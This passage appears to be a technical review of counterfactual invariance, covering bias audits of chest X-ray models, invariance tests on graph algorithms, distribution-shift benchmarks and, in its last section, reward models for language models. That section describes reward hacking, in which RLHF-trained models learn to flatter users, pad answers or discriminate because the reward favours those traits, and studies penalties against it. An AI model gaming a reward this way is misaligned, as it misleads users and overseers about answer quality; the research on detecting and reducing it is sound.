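| CheXpert, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 6.66 | 8.00 | 8.33 | 7.33 |

Ordinary risk, the loss on real images, sometimes fell as the bias grew. The measures that average over all versions were the most reliable. The measure that uses only the worst version was less reliable, perhaps because one badly generated image can determine the result.

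The count records only the direction of each step, and some steps were tiny. On CheXpert, the expected risks of the three models, in order of increasing sex bias, were 0.687, 0.699 and 0.699. The researchers also introduced the biases themselves, one kind at a time, so the test doesn't establish that the measures would correctly rank two hospital models with different unknown biases.

The flip rate and VCF don't need disease labels, so they are useful where diagnoses are missing. Ibrahim and colleagues found that these measures were strongly correlated with gaps in AUROC between demographic groups. However, the ordinary model also had a high flip rate in the test across datasets, at 14.3%, compared with 15.8% for the model with the strongest sex bias added in training and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. Most of the flips would therefore have happened without the added bias.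 They may reflect a real dependence on age and sex that the ordinary model had already learned or come from the generator's errors, and the flip rate doesn't distinguish the two. The difference in flip rate between two models tested with the same generator is easier to interpret than either model's rate alone.

An ordinary audit must estimate the average prediction for a rare group from the few patients in it, while a generator can produce an image of every patient as a member of that group. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that using the generated images makes the estimate less variable if the generator is correct and adds little noise. But more images can't correct a generator that is systematically wrong. The researchers advise using their measures alongside checks of the generator and conventional tests on outside data.

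### Passing by ignoring too much

A model that gives every input the same output has a flip rate, mean change and VCF of zero. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariant predictors need not be worst-case optimal using an example in which the only invariant predictor is constant. Poor accuracy would normally reveal a constant model. A model is more dangerous if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but has learned not to respond to a whole kind of change, including changes that should alter the answer.

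Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, studied this on a task where they could prove what the right answer was after every edit. Think of a map of villages and possible roads, each with a cost. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects all the villages, and the model has to say for each road whether it belongs to the set. Dong and Qin used three edits:

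- **One-road attachment.** They join a second map to the first by a single road. No loop can pass through both maps, so the answer for every original road stays the same.
- **Two-road attachment.** They join the second map by two roads. This creates a loop, and the most expensive road in the loop becomes unnecessary. They kept only cases in which it was one of the original roads, so exactly one original answer changes.
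- **Price cut.** They attach nothing, but make an unused road cheap enough to replace one that was in use. Exactly two answers change.

The model was a graph transformer, a neural network for such maps, and was trained on maps with 16 villages. Some versions had only ordinary training, while others also learned from one-road attachments, through extra training examples, a penalty for changes in the model's predictions, or a penalty for changes in its internal features. The tests attached 16 villages to another 16.

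| Measure | Ordinary training | With invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| One-road attachments that wrongly changed an answer | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
| Two-road attachments that changed the prediction for the affected road | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Price cuts that changed the prediction for an affected road | 99.5% | 99.5–99.6% |
| Accuracy on unedited maps (F1 score) | 0.998 | 0.998–0.999 |

Invariance training made the model more stable when its answers should stay the same, but it made the model miss many more attachments that mattered. Neither accuracy nor the price-cut test revealed this loss. An evaluation that combined one-road attachments with price cuts would have shown an improvement, because the share of correctly solved maps on which the model passed both tests rose from 97.0% to as much as 98.9%.

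The model probably learned to pay less attention to attachments in general because no attachment in training changed the answers. Dong and Qin saw the same loss when they only added the edited maps, with correct answers, to the training data, so augmentation is not automatically safer than a penalty in this respect.

The largest reduction in wrong changes, from 2.91% to 0.52%, came with a rise in missed changes from 2.4% to 34.0%. By a rough calculation, if both rates held in use, the invariance training would reduce total failures only when fewer than about 7% of attachments changed an answer.

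This trade-off is avoidable in this task. A map can be divided into blocks that stay connected when any one village is removed, and each road's answer depends only on its own block. When Dong and Qin ran the ordinary model separately on each block, wrong changes disappeared and the response to two-road attachments was 98.1%. Few practical problems have a known structure like this, but the result is a reason to look for one before adding a penalty.

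The study is limited to one generator of synthetic maps, and the two-road attachments differ from the price cuts in several ways, such as using unusually cheap connecting roads. The results therefore show that the choice of test can reverse the conclusion about a model, but not which difference between the tests was responsible. On larger maps, invariance training also reduced accuracy and the response to price cuts, so its harm was visible without a special test.

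### A test procedure

A sound test therefore needs edits that should not change the answer and edits of the same form that should. For a sentiment model trained to ignore the type of cuisine, the training edit might turn "tasty Mexican food" into "tasty Indian food". Replacing "tasty" with "tasteless" is also a one-word edit, but it should change the answer. Adding the sentence "I asked for a refund" should change the answer too, but it is a different form of edit, like the price cut. A model that has learned to ignore one-word replacements could still pass a test that uses only added sentences.

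1. Test the independence condition that fits the causal graph on held-out data. A clear violation means that the model isn't invariant. A pass means only that the test should continue.
2. Make pairs that differ in $Z$ but should have the same answer. Use a different tool from the one that made the training pairs, in case the model has learned to recognise its traces. Have people check a sample to see whether $Z$ really changed and whether anything else did.
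3. Measure the effect of editing itself. Rewrite the same examples without changing $Z$, or compare each edited image with a reconstruction of the original. If these edits cause almost as many flips, as paraphrases did in the medical questions of Yang and colleagues, the flips are weak evidence of dependence on $Z$.
4. Make answer-changing edits of the same form as the training edits, and some of another form. Where no theorem supplies the new answer, ask people for it without showing them the model's prediction.
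5. Run the model and an ordinarily trained one on all the pairs. For the answer-preserving edits, report the flip rate, mean change and VCF. For the answer-changing edits, report how often the new prediction is correct. Break both down by label and attribute, because a collapse in a small group can disappear in the average.
6. Compare the models pair by pair. In Dong and Qin's data, only the ordinary model responded to between 179 and 354 of 1,000 two-road attachments, while only the invariance-trained one responded to between 6 and 16, so chance can't explain the gap.
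7. Report the uncertainty. With a 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, zero flips in 380 pairs still allows a true flip rate of up to 1%.
8. Estimate how often each kind of change will occur in use, and weigh the two error rates accordingly. If answer-changing edits are common, a model with a slightly higher flip rate may well be the more accurate choice.

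## What experiments show about accuracy under distribution shift

A model can pass every test of invariance and still be less accurate than an ordinarily trained one, so the case for invariance depends on accuracy in new settings. Invariance has usually helped in experiments that change only the association between the label and the spurious attribute, a situation the theory covers. It has rarely improved on ordinary training when the data come from different hospitals, states or image collections, where many things change at once.

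### Three tests with BERT

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with the conditional penalty, with the marginal penalty and with no penalty, at a range of penalty weights. For their first test, they added an artificial attribute to 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They kept the first twenty tokens of each review and labelled it positive if it had four or five stars. A coin toss, $Z$, determined whether "the" and "and" became "thexxxxx" and "andxxxxx" or "theyyyyy" and "andyyyyy". They then resampled the reviews so that $Z$ matched the label in only 30% of them. The endings mean nothing, but a model that always predicted the opposite of $Z$ would be right 70% of the time.

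Because the researchers had created the attribute, they could make exact counterfactual pairs by swapping the endings. The problem is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the right one. It reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%, with little effect on training-distribution accuracy. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. Strong marginal penalties also made the predictions more stable, but accuracy was very low.

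The second test used a natural attribute, the sentiment of a review, with the star rating as a proxy. In the causal-direction task, the model predicted whether readers had found the review helpful. In the anti-causal task, it predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing" (boots, for example, typically don't). In both tasks, sentiment matched the label in 30% of the training reviews. The test sets had a range of other match rates, and half the labels in each were positive.

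The accuracy of the ordinary models fell steeply as sentiment matched the label in more of the test reviews. At 80%, the ordinary helpfulness model did worse than chance. The marginal penalty on helpfulness and the conditional penalty on clothing gave the best results under shift, as the causal graphs predict. These models were somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones on the training distribution because they no longer used sentiment. On the clothing task, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the attribute, which the researchers measured by swapping positive and negative adjectives.

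The helpfulness result is weaker evidence than the clothing result because the researchers created the association by changing how reviews were labeled. For clothing, they only chose which reviews to keep. For helpfulness, they set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so 70% of negative reviews counted as helpful in training but only 20% did in the 80% test set. The same negative review with the same number of votes could therefore be labeled helpful in one set and unhelpful in the other. Sentiment then affects the label directly, which the causal graph rules out.

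The third test used MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset mentioned earlier, where a word such as "not" in the second sentence makes the label "contradiction" much more likely. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. There was no shifted test set, so the researchers measured worst-group accuracy, grouping examples by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation. This is a reasonable substitute because the combinations that are rare in training would become common if the association reversed. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training.

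These tests support the theoretical claim that the penalty has to match the causal structure. However, the researchers built the Amazon test sets to satisfy the theory's conditions, keeping label frequencies fixed and changing only one association. They also reported results for a range of penalty weights but gave no rule for choosing one, so a developer without data from the shifted distribution might not find the models that did best.

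### Birds and X-rays

Makar and colleagues tested their weighted penalty on photographs of gulls and warblers pasted onto water and land. In training, 90% of the birds appeared on the expected background, and the test sets covered a range of other rates. Over 20 repetitions, the weighted penalty ranked the birds more accurately than the other methods, and its lead was greatest when the test rate was far from 90%. Weighting alone was the best method without a penalty. Random flips and rotations, a common form of data augmentation, did worse because they don't change the background. An unweighted penalty again produced stable but poor predictions.

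In their chest X-ray experiment, described earlier, the weighted penalty did better than ordinary training even on X-rays with the same association between sex and pneumonia as in training. This is surprising because the film example suggests the penalty should do worse there. With unlimited data and perfect training, no method can beat ordinary training on the training distribution, so the ordinary model must have fallen well short of the best possible one, perhaps because it had too little data. The experiment's results varied too much between runs to establish that invariance generally doesn't reduce accuracy on the training distribution.

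The shifted X-rays differed from the training data in how common pneumonia was, as well as in its association with sex. In training, 30% of patients had pneumonia, while in the shifted test half of each sex did. AUROC compares sick patients with healthy ones, so it doesn't depend directly on the proportion of each. But a developer who needs accurate yes-or-no diagnoses would have to correct for the change. The shift was also fairly mild, because it removed the association without reversing it.

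One method in this comparison, variance risk extrapolation (VREX), instead penalises differences in average loss between environments. Its AUROC was 0.57 with the shift and 0.60 without it, below ordinary training in both cases. Makar and colleagues attribute this to its failure to correct for biased sampling.

### When the association persists, disappears or reverses

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* compares accuracy under several data distributions that a model might face, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to use an invariant model. Six language models learned to distinguish the biographies of attorneys from those of paralegals. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women.

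The invariant method uses an editing model to rewrite each new biography once as a man's and once as a woman's, then predicts with a weighted average of the classifier's two outputs. The table shows AUROC on 582 biographies, averaged over the six models. The last column is for models trained on data in which gender and occupation were unrelated.

| Gender and occupation in the test | Ordinary model | Average over edited versions | Trained on balanced data |
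|---|---|---|---|
| Associated as in training | 0.988 | 0.921 | 0.958 |
| Unrelated | 0.747 | 0.924 | 0.949 |
| Reversed | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |

Averaging reduced the AUROC by 0.07 when the association persisted and raised it by 0.18 when the association disappeared. When the association reversed, the ordinary model ranked most pairs of biographies in the wrong order, and averaging raised the AUROC by 0.66. As in the film example, averaging caused a loss only when the association persisted, and that loss was smaller than the possible gain.

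The gain also depended on how strong the association was in training. When the training rate was 75% instead of 95%, the ordinary model still reached 0.878 on reversed data, compared with 0.957 for averaging. When gender and occupation were unrelated in training, the two methods performed about equally well.

The test favoured averaging in one respect, because it included only paralegal biographies that the editing model could successfully rewrite for either gender. It therefore doesn't show how the method performs on texts that are hard to edit. Training on balanced data did better than averaging in all three conditions, but it requires labelled data and access to the model's weights.

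### Shifts between data sources

Balancing the data also did best in the main experiment of Tan and colleagues, who tested 18 methods on text pooled from two sources. Their toolkit, DeconDTN, creates training and test sets with a chosen association between source and label. In training, 20% of texts from one source and 80% from the other had a positive label. In the main test, these rates were reversed. In both sets, half the texts came from each source and half had a positive label, so only the association changed.

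The three main tasks were detecting drug abuse in clinical notes (SHAC), predicting a patient's death from hospital notes (MIMIC-Location), and detecting hate speech. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random settings, picked the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and retrained with five random seeds. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the reversed data for ERM and the most relevant alternatives.

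| Method | Drug abuse | Patient death | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Discarding examples until source and label are unrelated | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Repeating rare examples instead | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| LISA | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Marginal matching with MMD | 85% | 38% | 51% | 58% |
| Group robust optimisation | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
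| Conditional adversarial training | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |

Discarding data raised the average by eight points. Most of the specialised methods scored within two points of ERM, and the exceptions, such as LISA, used some form of balanced sampling. Results were similar on three other datasets, where the attributes were sex, race and text genre.

The last row is the most relevant to counterfactual invariance. Conditional adversarial training penalises features from which a second model, given the label, can predict the source. This is meant to enforce $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, the condition that Tan and colleagues derive for this problem. On average, it did no better than ERM. The conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues targets the same condition and did help in their experiments. The implementation may explain the difference, since the two penalties measure dependence in different ways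 and adversarial training is often unstable. The settings may also have been wrong, since the validation data contained the same association as the training data. A developer therefore can't assume that a method will work because it targets the right condition.

Worst-group accuracy here probably means the lowest accuracy on any source, rather than on any combination of label and source. Accuracy on a fixed combination shouldn't depend on how common that combination is, but the reported figures changed strongly with the mix. A source's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on its positive and negative texts, so it can change with the mix. This would explain why the strength of the association between label and source, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation in ERM's worst-group accuracy across test sets. Developers can use this pattern to estimate accuracy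 under a new mix from the accuracy under a few simulated mixes.

ERM's accuracy on the reversed data never came close to its accuracy on the original distribution at any point in training, so stopping at a different time would not have solved the problem. ERM's accuracy on the training distribution also poorly predicted which runs would do well after the reversal.

The experiments covered only two sources at a time, one strength of association in training and one direction of reversal. Discarding examples also leaves less data when the attribute has many values. In a hospital network with hundreds of small clinics, for example, the rarest combination of clinic and label limits how much data remains.

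### Shifts that nobody designed

The evidence for specialised methods has long been weaker under natural shifts. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing a model's settings. Earlier comparisons had used different networks, datasets and rules for choosing settings. Under DomainBed's uniform conditions, carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods on all the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

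DomainBed tested methods that use environment labels, not counterfactual invariance to a named attribute, and its domains may differ without a change in one particular association. Its results are therefore evidence about a different requirement, but its warning about hyperparameter settings also applies to the penalty weight of an invariant predictor.

A second line of work compares choices of features for tabular data. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) sorted the features of 16 datasets into causes of the label, arguable causes, effects of the label and other features. Models that used every feature outperformed those restricted to causes or arguable causes, both on the original distribution and in new domains, according to the summary in *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025).

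Nastl and Hardt's result counts against restricting a predictor to the causes of the label, which is the aim of invariant causal prediction. A counterfactually invariant predictor can also use effects of the label, such as a reviewer's wording. Their comparison would test counterfactual invariance only if the discarded features were the ones that some chosen attribute influences.

Reddy and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with five methods on eight datasets. The tasks included predicting hospital readmission and whether a household receives food stamps. Two of the methods used ERM, one with boosted decision trees and the other with a neural network. The table shows average accuracy in new domains.

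| Method | Conservatively chosen causes | Arguable causes added | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| ERM, neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Robust optimisation | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

ERM with decision trees did best, and every method did worst with the smallest set of features. Most of the improvement came from adding arguable causes. Adding the remaining features raised the decision trees' accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. The study is therefore stronger evidence against very strict feature selection than for using every available feature.

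The low figures for IRM and VREX are averages over five random choices of settings. Both methods depend heavily on a penalty weight, so a developer who tuned them would probably get better results. None of the five methods tests counterfactual invariance, because none is given a spurious attribute or pairs of examples that differ in one.

### Is hidden confounding the reason?

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ERM and non-causal features to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable $U$ affects both the inputs and the label. In the food stamp data, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. When the distribution of $U$ differs between states, the relationship between the recorded inputs and the label can differ too, so there may be no stable relationship for an invariant method to find.

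In simulated data, the outcome rises with an input within each environment, but environments with higher inputs have lower outcomes overall. A regression on the pooled data therefore fits a falling line, and IRM, VREX and robust optimisation produce similar errors. Giving the regression summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of the input, recovers the rising relationship. Adding a recorded variable that reflects $U$ improves the predictions further.

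The guarantee for invariant predictors does not cover this kind of confounding, because it holds only if the confounder does not directly affect the part of the input that the spurious attribute leaves unchanged. If a state's policy affects both income and eligibility, a predictor can be invariant to sex or race and still predict poorly in another state.

The simulation shows that hidden confounding could produce the observed pattern, but the evidence that it does so in the real datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured shifts in the inputs, the labels and the relationships between them, and took the presence of all three as a sign of hidden confounding. But these shifts could have other causes. For example, if one state changes its eligibility rules for food stamps, the relationship between income and receiving them changes even with no hidden variable.

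Some of the measurements also can't be correct. The estimated information that the environment adds about the label, once the inputs are known, is between 1.9 and 2.2 for six of the eight datasets and 1.88 for a seventh, hypertension. These tasks have yes-or-no labels, and nothing can provide more than one bit of information about such a label.

Their theory has a problem too. For features $\phi$, environment $E$ and prediction $\hat{Y}$, they start from the identity

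$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y \mid E) + \tfrac12\big[I(Y;E) + I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E \mid Y) - I(Y;E \mid \phi)\big] - I(\phi;Y \mid \hat Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term on the right measures how well the features predict the label within each environment. The last is the information that the final prediction fails to use. Reddy and colleagues argue that under hidden confounding the bracket is zero, so a method should concentrate on the relationships inside each environment.

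The identity is correct, but the bracket isn't always zero. Suppose there are two equally common environments, each with its own value of $U$. The feature and the label each agree with $U$ in 90% of cases, and the feature has only a tiny effect on the label. Within either environment, the feature is almost useless for predicting the label. In the pooled data, however, the two agree in about $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of cases, and the feature provides about 0.32 bits of information about the label, all of which comes from the bracket.

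A variable that reflects an important hidden cause can improve predictions even if it doesn't affect the label itself, so an analyst should remove it only for a specific reason. The analyst has such a reason when the variable's association with the label is likely to change in the new setting and the hidden cause isn't worth tracking.

### Can the benchmarks show a benefit?

A different explanation is that many benchmarks contain no shift that would make a model less accurate for using spurious features. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) start from "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which models with higher accuracy on the original distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the new one. If spurious features were harmful under these shifts, the models that relied on them most should have been more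 accurate on the original distribution and less accurate on the new one.

In the film example, three hypothetical models base their predictions on the genre in some share of reviews, chosen at random, and on the wording in the rest.

| Share of reviews in which the model follows genre | Accuracy in training | Accuracy where genre agrees 80% of the time | Accuracy where genre agrees 10% of the time |
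|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 90% | 80% | 10% |

At the 80% site, the model that relies most on genre is still the best, so accuracy there rises with training accuracy. At the 10% site, the order is reversed. ERM would always score higher than the invariant model on a benchmark built from sites like the 80% site, even though the invariant model would be far better at the 10% site. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, many popular benchmarks resemble the 80% site and so are unsuitable for evaluating the removal of spurious features.

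A benchmark's choice of domains can have the same effect. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST in which colour disagrees with the label, as it does in the usual test domain. Models could then train on one reversed domain before being tested on the other, and the worst result moved much closer to the typical one.

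Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that average accuracy can hide the harm done by spurious correlations. Their search method, OODSelect, looks inside standard test sets for groups of similar examples on which models with higher accuracy on the original distribution do worse. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, sometimes making up more than half of the test set. They were responding to the usual reading of accuracy on the line, which is that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. On that reading, the benchmarks are sound, and ERM wins because most real shifts resemble the 80% site.

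A search for examples on which better models fail will always find some by chance, so the existence of these groups isn't surprising. Their size and the similarity of the examples within them are better evidence that the failures aren't due to chance. If the groups correspond to real populations, such as one hospital's patients, a developer who serves mostly those patients would be wrong to rely on average accuracy.

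The test for a faulty benchmark also has limits, because models differ in general quality as well as in their use of spurious features. A film classifier that gets better at understanding wording improves at both sites, even if it relies on genre as much as before. If models differ mostly in general quality, their accuracy at the two sites can rise together even on a benchmark where relying on genre does harm. Accuracy on the line is therefore a reason to check what changed between the two datasets, but it doesn't prove that the association stayed helpful.

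Faulty benchmarks do not fully explain ERM's success either. In the main test of Tan and colleagues, the association was fully reversed and ERM did badly, but most specialised methods did no better. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar problem for methods that can also use a few unlabelled examples from the new domain. On three benchmarks with spurious correlations, most existing methods did poorly and some did worse than ERM. The paper's own method, which is not a test of counterfactual invariance, improved on ERM's accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. A suitable benchmark can therefore reveal large gains, but only for methods that reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

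The table brings the experiments together by what changed and who gained.

| Study | Change between training and test | Was invariance to a named attribute the aim? | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues, Amazon reviews | Association weakens or reverses | Yes | The penalty that matches the causal graph; ordinary training if nothing changes |
| Veitch and colleagues, MNLI | None, but worst group measured | Yes | Conditional penalty in the worst group, with a small overall loss |
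| Makar and colleagues, birds and X-rays | Association changes (birds) or disappears (X-rays) | Yes | Weighted penalty; on X-rays, even without a shift |
| *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, biographies | Association persists, disappears or reverses | Yes | Ordinary model if it persists; averaging over edits otherwise |
| Tan and colleagues, pooled text | Association reverses | For some methods | Balanced training data; most specialised methods close to ERM |
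| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, DomainBed | New domains, several changes at once | No, environment-based methods | No clear gain over ERM |
| Nastl and Hardt, tabular data | New domains, several changes at once | No, selection of causal features | Models with all features |
| Reddy and colleagues, tabular data | New domains, several changes at once | No, ERM and environment-based methods | ERM with decision trees |
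| *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* | New domain with spurious correlations | No, adaptation with unlabelled data | The proposed method; some older ones fell below ERM |

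## Use in reward models and language models

In the experiments so far, researchers constructed the shifted data or collected them in a new place. A reward model causes its own distribution shift. Developers train it to score a language model's answers as people would, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives higher scores for a property because of a spurious correlation, the language model learns to produce more of that property.

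The training data are comparisons. A person reads two answers to a prompt $x$ and prefers one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. The reward model $r$ usually learns from these choices by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

which is small when preferred answers get higher scores. But preferred answers also tend to be longer, more flattering or more neatly formatted, so rewarding these properties lowers the loss too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, treat length and flattery as spurious attributes and want the reward to be counterfactually invariant to them.

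### How optimisation amplifies a bias

Training against a reward can turn a small bias into a large one. The usual objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model has moved from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

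Suppose a flattering opening appears in exactly one answer of each training pair, and people prefer that answer 80% of the time. A reward model with no other information gives flattery a bonus of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Optimising against this reward with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $4^{10}$, or about a million. If the starting model flattered in 1% of its answers, the optimised one does so in 99.99%. The opening was a fairly good sign of quality in the training pairs, but it no longer is, because nearly all answers, good or bad, now begin with it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without a matching improvement in the answers.

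The guarantee of Veitch and colleagues covers only changes in confounding or selection. An optimised model also produces new kinds of text and may exploit errors in the reward that are unrelated to $Z$. Exact invariance still helps, because if flattery never changes an answer's reward, training gives the model no direct incentive to flatter.

An independence condition doesn't ensure even that. A reward model could raise its scores for flattery in answers about history and lower them by the same amount in answers about science. Its scores could then be independent of flattery overall, as in the two-coin example, but a language model trained to maximise those scores would flatter everyone who asks about history.

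### An independence penalty on the reward

Wang and colleagues nevertheless use an independence penalty, because true counterfactual answers are hard to produce. They sort answers into $M$ bins by the value of $Z$ and minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$ and MMD is the distance between distributions from the earlier penalties. A conditional version computes the penalty separately for preferred and rejected answers.

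| Bias | Spurious attribute $Z$ |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Whether the answer contains "Yes, you are right." |
| Length | Length of the answer, in 10, 20 or 30 bins |
| Concept | Whether a review mentions a topic such as food |
| Discrimination | 60 combinations of age, gender and race |

In the main tests, the researchers trained Llama-3 8B, a language model, against each reward model and examined its answers. To test for flattery, they used prompts in which an unsure user suggests the correct answer, and added the agreeing phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

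The conditional penalty's advantage fits the theory, although Wang and colleagues derive the marginal condition. In their causal graph, annotators react to the attribute, but in this dataset the researchers added the phrase after they knew which answer was preferred. The label therefore influenced the attribute, as in an anti-causal problem. Since 80% of the answers with the phrase are preferred, a reward model that responds only to correctness violates the marginal condition and satisfies the conditional one.

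The figures may exaggerate the improvement. A model that used the phrase in 97% of its answers would use it in all 50 answers for only about a fifth of prompts. The user's suggestion is also always correct, so the test measures how often the model uses a stock phrase, not whether it is willing to agree with mistakes.

For concept bias, the researchers filtered reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept. The language model labeled each review as positive or negative. The table averages the results over three concepts per dataset. The bias score measures how much mentioning the concept shifts the predictions in either direction, and zero is best.

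| Reward model | Yelp: accuracy, bias | IMDB: accuracy, bias | Amazon shoes: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70%, 13.9 | 74%, 18.2 | 67%, 9.9 |
| Marginal penalty | 98%, 3.8 | 88%, 11.7 | 65%, 2.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 99%, 0.6 | 58%, 6.2 | 82%, 1.8 |

Accuracy here is measured on reviews that mention the concept. The conditional penalty gave lower bias than the marginal penalty for eight of the nine concepts. One would expect this because every review enters the data twice, once with the right label and once with the wrong one. A reward model that always favours "positive" for reviews about food therefore gives each of them one high score and one low score, as an accurate model would, so the marginal penalty doesn't distinguish the two models. On IMDB, however, the conditional penalty reduced accuracy to near chance.

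The marginal penalty's gains on Yelp and IMDB need another explanation. Training against the ordinary reward model may have gone badly, since accuracy was only 38% on one group of shoe reviews.

The marginal penalty reduced discrimination more than the conditional penalty did. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as who should get a kidney transplant, it lowered the average effect of age, gender and race from 0.121 to 0.058, while the conditional penalty lowered it to 0.084. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

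### Length, quality and comparisons

To study length bias, Wang and colleagues compared 60 language models trained against penalised rewards with 56 trained against an ordinary reward, in most cases with a simple deduction for length. The penalised rewards gave better results overall. Stronger penalties also moved shorter answers up the reward model's ranking. This could mean that the preference for longer answers disappeared, as invariance requires, or that it reversed.

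Length fits the theory badly because it can reflect real quality. Suppose 70% of long answers are good but only 40% of short ones, because a complete answer takes more words. Completeness then causes length, so it belongs to the part of the answer that length does not affect, and an invariant reward may depend on it. But such a reward is higher on average for long answers, so the penalty discourages it. If a word limit determines how much detail fits, length instead affects detail, and an invariant reward cannot depend on that detail at all. Most developers want to exclude padding, which a word count can't distinguish from content.

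A second problem is that each label compares two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Scores for different prompts therefore have no common baseline, yet the penalty compares them. If most long answers respond to essay questions, part of the score difference between length bins may come from these arbitrary constants.

The penalty also requires somebody to name the attribute. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from the first. Another network is trained to predict people's preferences from the second part, while training removes from that part whatever information makes this possible. Further terms in the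 training loss limit the information in each part and require the two together to reconstruct the original representation.

In theory, this objective can't identify a spurious feature. If length predicts preferences in the training data, it is useful for the reward and unwanted in the second part, so training would tend to move it into the first. CausalRM did well in experiments all the same, and these covered all three kinds of evidence:

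- **Invariance.** On maths problems, the average reward barely varied with the length of the answer, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups.
- **Accuracy on shifted data.** The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers, and to 30% of both in the test. This cost CausalRM 1.7 points of accuracy and an ordinary reward model 11.4.
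- **Behaviour.** A language model trained against CausalRM solved 89.6% of problems from unfamiliar maths datasets, compared with 83.1% for an ordinary reward model and 88.5% for the best alternative.

The last comparison suggests that much of the gain in behaviour doesn't depend on this particular way of splitting the representation.

### Pairs that differ in quality or in nothing relevant

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that specifies the qualities that should affect the reward, without having to identify the spurious attributes. A language model lists the qualities that an answer needs, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

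These edits aren't enough, because the attributes are entangled. A clearer explanation is often longer, so the reward model could learn from them that length is good. The method, Crome, therefore also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is of any use there, so the correct result is a tie, although one is still longer. With $\Delta$ for the difference in score within a pair, the loss is

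$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The second sum pushes $\Delta$ towards zero.

The method assumes that what the reward model learns from irrelevant answers carries over to relevant ones. But a model could score every tied pair equally by checking relevance first, and still favour length among relevant answers. The theorem of Srivastava and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that spurious attributes are not effects of the qualities that matter, and length can be an effect of clarity.

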